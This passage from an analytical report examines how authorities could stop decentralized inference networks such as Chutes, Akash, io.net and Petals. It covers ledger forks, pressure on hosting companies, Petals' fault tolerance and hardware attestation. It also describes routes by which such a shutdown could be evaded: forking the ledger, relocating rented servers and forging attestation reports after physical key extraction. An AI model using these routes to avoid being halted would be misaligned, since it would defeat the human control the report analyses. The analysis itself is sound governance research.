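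On 2 March, Sun's side replaced all 20 witnesses. The exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex had helped by voting with their customers' tokens. The new witnesses then unfroze the company's tokens.

Sun's opponents launched Hive, a copy of the ledger, on 20 March, about three days after announcing it. They copied the accounts, posts and balances but left out the company's tokens. Several of the replaced witnesses ran the new ledger, exchanges began trading its token, and popular applications such as the card game Splinterlands later moved to it. Steem continued separately, and in May its witnesses seized about $5 million in tokens from dozens of accounts, many of which belonged to Hive's supporters.

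Besides a copy of the code, Hive needed people to produce blocks, exchanges to give its token a price, and users to keep posting. It got all of these quickly because the people who left already ran the servers, knew each other, and had weeks to prepare during the dispute.

#### Whether an inference network could do the same

| What has to move | Steem to Hive | Bittensor and Chutes |
|---|---|---|
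| Code | Public | Public for the ledger; Chutes keeps some security checks private |
| Balances | Copied from the ledger | Token balances can be copied, but customers' balances are in Chutes' database |
| Block producers | Experienced witnesses moved | New operators would have to replace the approved validators |
| Token value | Exchanges listed the new token | Exchanges would have to list a second TAO |
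| Users | Could visit a new website and see their old posts | Need a working gateway and GPUs |

If the Triumvirate blocked payments but Chutes' managers wanted to continue, a fork could plausibly start within days, and the service would keep running in the meantime. The organizers would need to copy the ledger, recruit new chain validators and remove the master key, and Chutes would need to read miners' registrations from the copy. Organizing a fork in secret or under legal threat would take longer than it took Hive's founders, who worked openly.

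Miners might not earn enough to pay their bills even if the new ledger kept running. If the new version of TAO traded at 20% of the old price and Chutes' tokens kept their value relative to it, miners' daily pay would fall from about $32,000 to $6,400. That would be enough to run 142 GPUs instead of 710. An authority could push the new token's price even lower by persuading the big exchanges not to list it. Miners might also hesitate to move if they feared that the Triumvirate would take their tokens on the old ledger, as Steem's witnesses did.

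If an authority had instead closed Chutes' gateway, copying the ledger would not have restored service. Outsiders would still have had to replace the gateway, which could have taken weeks or months. The revival of Covenant's subnet supports this estimate. Its code was public and some of its developers were available, yet about a month later the new team was working on a far smaller model.

For Akash, a fork would mainly restore the ability to rent new machines. io.net has no ledger of its own to copy, and its customers' accounts are on the company's servers. Petals would be the easiest to restart, because anyone could publish, the same day, a version of its software with new starting addresses. It would produce text again once enough volunteers joined.

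## Node operators and the hardware makers that vouch for their machines

The computation stops only when someone switches off the machines or disconnects them, and mostly the node operators and the companies that host their servers can do that. A fork, a rule change or a prosecution leaves the GPUs running. Open entry weakens leverage over the machines more directly than any other kind of leverage, because a new operator can replace one who leaves.

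### Who runs the machines

Chutes probably has few hobbyist miners. TAO Daily's *How a handful of idealists built the worlds largest open source inference* reports that about 50 miners supplied thousands of GPU instances, including H200s and the newer B200s. If the total was 2,000 GPUs, the average miner had 40, enough to fill five eight-GPU servers. A business of that size normally rents servers or space in a data center. The article is undated, but it gives a higher revenue than Chutes earned in summer 2026, so the network has probably shrunk since.

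Ten of those miners may supply about half of Chutes' hardware. TAO Daily's *Analytics for the Top Daily Earning Subnets and Miners in Bittensor* reports that Chutes' top ten miners each earned at least 10 TAO a day. Pine Analytics estimates that all of Chutes' miners together received about 212 TAO a day in March 2026, which would give the top ten at least 47% of the total. Chutes pays for computing time, so earnings roughly follow hardware. But TAO Daily's figures are undated, and if total pay was higher when they were collected, the top ten's minimum share was lower.

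On Chutes, the number of accounts is a fair guide to the number of operators, because a miner's second account would only compete with the first. However, Chutes is developing a mining pool, which could put many owners' GPUs behind one account. Other subnets can look more dispersed than they are. In November 2024, Taostats' *Subnet Distribution Data* showed that ten of the 60 owners on one non-inference subnet held 121 of its 210 occupied slots.

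Akash has more operators with less hardware. Akash Network listed 73 active providers with 645 GPUs in November 2024, about nine each. When Nanos, Nishball and Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis tested the marketplace for their review *Akash Network*, it showed 64 active providers. They couldn't rent a single H100 or H200, and while they waited, no provider bid on their requests for consumer cards such as the RTX 4090. Akash Network reported more than 1,000 GPUs for 2025.

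CoinClear, an anonymous review site, reports that Akash had 200 to 300 providers in early 2026, mostly in North America and Europe. That figure is hard to reconcile with the other counts, and Own Your Mind, an anonymous rating site, says the number fell during 2025. Homenode brings in home computers, while another plan would place network-owned GPUs in business data centers, under operators the network has vetted.

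io.net's suppliers are independent data centers, cryptocurrency mining operations and private clusters, according to Web3Connect's *io.net*. Own Your Mind gives a figure of 327,000 verified GPUs in more than 138 countries. CoinClear's *io.net* considers the number in active, useful service to be far lower, which is more believable after the fake GPUs of 2024. The number of countries means little in any case. Most of them could have one GPU each while nearly all the rest were in the United States.

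Reliable breakdowns by country or hosting company are hard to find for all three networks. An authority would have to build its own.

### What an internet address gives away

Chutes requires each GPU server to have its own public internet address. Public registries show which company holds an address, and usually in which country. For a rented server, that company is normally the host, which knows who pays for the machine and where it is in the building. The host can disconnect the server within minutes without knowing anything about the model it runs.

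On many subnets, miners publish their server's address on the ledger, and sites like Taostats group miners by address. Chutes tells its miners not to publish theirs because it considers this a security risk. Chutes therefore holds the complete list of addresses, which its gateway needs to work.

An authority that could make Chutes hand over the list could also make it close the gateway, which would be much quicker. The list would be most useful after the gateway closed, if the authority feared that miners would connect to a successor. On Akash, any customer who rents a machine learns the address of the provider's server, because prompts go there directly.

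Hosts may be easier to reach than miners, since there are probably fewer of them. Chutes' instructions mention Latitude and Massed Compute as places to rent GPU servers, and 50 miners could easily be renting from just ten such companies. If one host stopped serving them, several miners would then go offline at once, as happened to Solana validators hosted by Hetzner.

But the company that sells access to a GPU often doesn't run it. Via Bandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud 2026 Q3* (2026) indexed 588 sellers in 48 countries and could verify that 157 ran their own machines. Many of the others resell access to someone else's. An authority may have to go through a reseller to find the building where a machine is kept, and a host in an uncooperative country can ignore the request.

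### Ten operators out of 200

The number of operators doesn't show how many would have to leave before a particular model stopped. Take an invented network of 200 operators, ten of whom own most of the memory:

| Made-up figures | 10 large operators | 190 small operators |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per operator | 64, in servers of 8 | 4, in one server |
| Memory per GPU | 141 GB | 24 GB |
| GPUs in total | 640 | 760 |
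| Memory in total | 90,240 GB | 18,240 GB |
| Memory in one server | 1,128 GB | 96 GB |

The network offers a large model that needs 1,000 GB of memory and a small one that needs 16 GB. If the ten large operators disconnect, 95% of the operators and 54% of the GPUs remain. The large model stops running because no remaining server has enough memory for it, but the small one can still run on the remaining 760 GPUs. If ten small operators disconnect instead, the network loses less than 3% of its GPUs and both models keep running.

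Chutes' newest hardware shows how much can depend on one operator. In June 2026, Agar announced in *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris* the network's first protected servers with B200 and B300 GPUs, which a miner named Pierre had helped bring in. The first model to use them was NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3 Ultra. Agar doesn't say how many other miners have such servers.

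Large operators are also the hardest to replace. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that some big hosting companies no longer rent out single servers and that some customers have renewed contracts for older H100s through 2028. A new operator could buy a gaming card the same day but might wait months for a rack of H200s.

In an emergency involving one of the largest open-weight models, the authority might therefore need to reach only ten companies. For a model that fits on a gaming card, it would have to reach nearly everyone who had downloaded the model, including people outside the network.

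The small operators in the example could also bring the large model back by splitting it across their GPUs. They would need at least 42 GPUs, belonging to 11 operators, and software that passes each prompt from one operator to the next. Chutes isn't set up for this, but Petals was.

### How Petals coped with failing servers

Petals' volunteers had smaller machines than Chutes' miners and were harder to list. In Borzunov and colleagues' 2022 test of BLOOM, four of the 14 servers were behind firewalls and communicated through a relay.

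*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) adds results for a newer model, Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters. On three small data center GPUs with a fast connection, the model produced 2.3 text tokens per second. The speed fell to 1.6 tokens per second when each round trip between machines took a tenth of a second.

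The 2023 work mainly dealt with servers that drop out partway through an answer. Each server in the chain keeps a working record of the text so far, and a server that fails loses its record. In Petals, the user's program keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each server. If a server drops out, the program sends that copy to a replacement, which rebuilds the record and continues the answer.

To test this, Borzunov and colleagues split a small version of BLOOM among four GPUs and made transfers between them fail at random. They compared Petals with a standard method that starts the whole text again after each failure. These are the speeds for a text of 1,024 text tokens:

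| Chance that a transfer fails | Standard method, text tokens per second | Petals, text tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11.8 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.48 | 7.8 |
| 1 in 100 | Did not finish within an hour | 2.2 |

Each text token needs a transfer to each of the four GPUs, so at the highest failure rate something failed about once every 25 tokens. Petals still ran at a fifth of its normal speed. The researchers also shut down random servers while the full system was running, to check that its answers stayed correct. An authority that switched off volunteers' machines one at a time would therefore slow Petals down without stopping it.

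Petals stops working if it loses every server that holds a particular block of layers. BLOOM has 70 blocks, and a swarm missing one of them can't generate any text, even if it has eight copies of each of the other 69.

Petals repairs such gaps by rebalancing. Servers regularly check which blocks are scarce, and a server replaces its blocks with others if the switch would eventually make the whole swarm at least 20% faster. Filling a gap always meets that threshold.

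Borzunov and colleagues simulated a swarm of 206 servers, each with room for one to ten of BLOOM's blocks. The number online rose and fell each day between about 15 and 110. With rebalancing, the swarm always had a complete model. When new arrivals chose scarce blocks but existing servers never changed theirs, the speed dropped quickly as servers left. When servers picked their blocks at random, the swarm was missing part of the model most of the time.

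The average server has room for 5.5 blocks, so 105 servers can hold about eight copies of each. Removing the eight or so servers that hold a particular block would cut off every user, but only until other servers loaded it. As a rough estimate, the authority would have to remove about 93 of the 105 servers for a lasting halt, leaving fewer than the 13 needed to hold one complete copy of the model.

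The short halt might last a quarter of an hour. Five blocks of BLOOM at reduced precision take up about 12.5 GB, which a server can download in 17 minutes at 100 megabits per second, the minimum speed Petals recommended for servers. A swarm with little spare memory would be much easier to stop permanently.

### What China's Bitcoin mining ban did

The best-known removal of computing hardware from an open network followed China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining. At the time, China had more mining than any other country. The network's computing power fell steeply within weeks and recovered within months, and Bitcoin continued to process transactions throughout. Many owners shipped their machines abroad, notably to the United States and Kazakhstan, while miners in other countries expanded and some in China continued in secret.

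The recovery is what the simple model of node numbers predicts, since Bitcoin went on paying out new coins on the same schedule.

GPUs differ from Bitcoin mining machines in ways that make a network's recovery both harder and easier. A Bitcoin machine can do almost nothing but mine, so its owner had to move it, sell it or leave it idle. A GPU can switch to other work without being moved, so the inference network would probably lose it.

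GPU servers are also harder to move than Bitcoin machines, which need little more than cheap electricity and a basic internet connection. Servers with data center GPUs need good cooling and fast networks, and American export controls restrict where the most powerful ones can go.

Miners who rent servers can relocate more easily than those who own them, because they have no hardware to move. If a host in one country drops them, they can rent a server in another, download the same public model and be ready within a day. This works only if servers are available, and the 2026 shortage makes that doubtful for the largest GPUs.

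Users of an inference network would also notice a ban sooner than Bitcoin's users did. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle so that fewer machines can process the same number of transactions. If a busy inference network lost half its GPUs, it would have to turn away about half its prompts.

Owners could ship their machines out of China because they generally kept possession of them. Seizing the hardware would prevent this, but only within the country that seized it. Stopping a network spread over many countries would require governments to cooperate, and they have few arrangements for doing so. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. But they think countries couldn't yet verify one another's compliance with an agreement to detect and respond to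 computing emergencies, and could "maybe" do so after five years of serious effort.

### Approval from Intel, NVIDIA and Chutes

An authority may be able to keep a machine out of the network without being able to seize it. Chutes' protected nodes run inside a sealed-off area that the machine's owner can't look into, and they need approval before they can start. The approval depends on attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed report of which chips and software it is running. Chutes describes the process:

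1. As the node starts, its Intel processor records a fingerprint of each important piece of software that it loads.
2. Chutes' validator sends the node a random number, so that the node can't reuse an old report.
3. The node returns a report signed by the processor, which includes the random number and the fingerprints, and a second report from its NVIDIA GPUs.
4. The validator checks that the reports come from genuine chips and compares the fingerprints with an approved configuration.
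5. If everything matches, a Chutes server releases the key to the node's encrypted disk. Without it, the node can't finish starting.
6. From then on, the node runs only applications that carry Chutes' signature.

Agar writes in *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* that Chutes also checks the reports when a miner adds a machine to the network and every time the machine loads an application. Chutes publishes the list of configurations it accepts.

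#### Who could withdraw approval

Chutes, Intel and NVIDIA could each withdraw approval. The speeds in this table are estimates.

| Action | What stops | What continues | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes removes a configuration from its list | Nodes with that configuration can't restart, join or load another model | Models already running | Minutes |
| Chutes stops signing applications | New and updated applications | Applications it has already signed | Immediate, for new applications |
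| Intel or NVIDIA revokes the certificates of particular chips | Nodes with those chips fail their next check | Models already running | Hours to weeks |

If the chip makers revoked certificates, it would take longer to have an effect, because whoever checks the reports must first download the latest revocation list. Chutes could ignore the list, though customers who check the reports themselves would notice.

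None of these actions switches off a GPU, so nodes would drop out only when they had to restart or load a different model. If 5% of the nodes did so each day, half would be gone in about two weeks. To immediately stop the models already running, Chutes would stop sending them prompts.

Attestation is useful to an authority because it makes such a halt last longer. A miner would have to wipe a protected node and install other software before connecting it to a successor's gateway.

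Intel and NVIDIA are American companies, so a US government order could affect a miner's hardware in any country. The companies would need to know which chips to revoke. The reports could help, because each Intel report contains an identifier for its processor, and Chutes lets users retrieve the reports of running nodes. Revoking a whole generation of chips would be simpler, but it would also disrupt banks, hospitals and cloud companies that use the same protection. Neither company appears to have revoked approval to stop an AI service.

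#### Nodes that don't need approval

A miner who loses approval can still rent out the same GPUs without protected computing on Akash or io.net, where customers don't generally ask for attestation. Akash added protected computing in July 2026, according to Simplify's *Akash Network*, but a customer who only wants a cheap GPU has little reason to require it.

Chutes may still use unprotected nodes. Agar wrote in June 2026 that the company had finished moving every active application to protected hardware. But Chutes' *Secure, Private, and Isolated Compute* reports that on 8 November only 10 of the 18 models in its catalog were marked as protected. Chutes may have added unprotected models after June, or the catalog may be missing some labels. If the labels are right, withdrawing approval would not affect the other eight models.

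#### Forged reports

Attestation also became less trustworthy in autumn 2025, when researchers published two attacks on Intel's system. Someone with physical access to a server could extract the keys that sign its reports and forge reports for other machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, explains that software updates can't fix the weakness in existing chips. Intel considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its protection.

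This matters more for an open network than for a large cloud company, whose guards keep strangers away from the servers. A miner who owns a server can open it at any time. After a revocation, a skilled miner might be able to pass off a banned machine as an approved one, but most miners would probably find it easier to rent out their GPUs elsewhere.

The attacks have also led networks to restrict which operators can join. According to the review, every network that published a response to the attacks either already controlled entry or began to. These restrictions give an authority more leverage, because whoever keeps a list of approved operators can remove an operator from it.

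Intel has also designed a system in which a hosting company signs a statement that a particular processor is in its care. The host, which can already unplug the machine, could then also withhold approval. The tools for this system weren't available when the review appeared.

#### Protection that the operator leaves off

Attestation is useful only if the operator relies on it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a breach at Phala, a company that sells only protected inference. The affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

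OpenRouter, which had supplied most of Phala's traffic, responded by disconnecting Phala, without needing any action from Intel, NVIDIA or Phala itself. OpenRouter's traffic to Phala had been 40 to 75 billion text tokens a day, and it was zero after 11 November.
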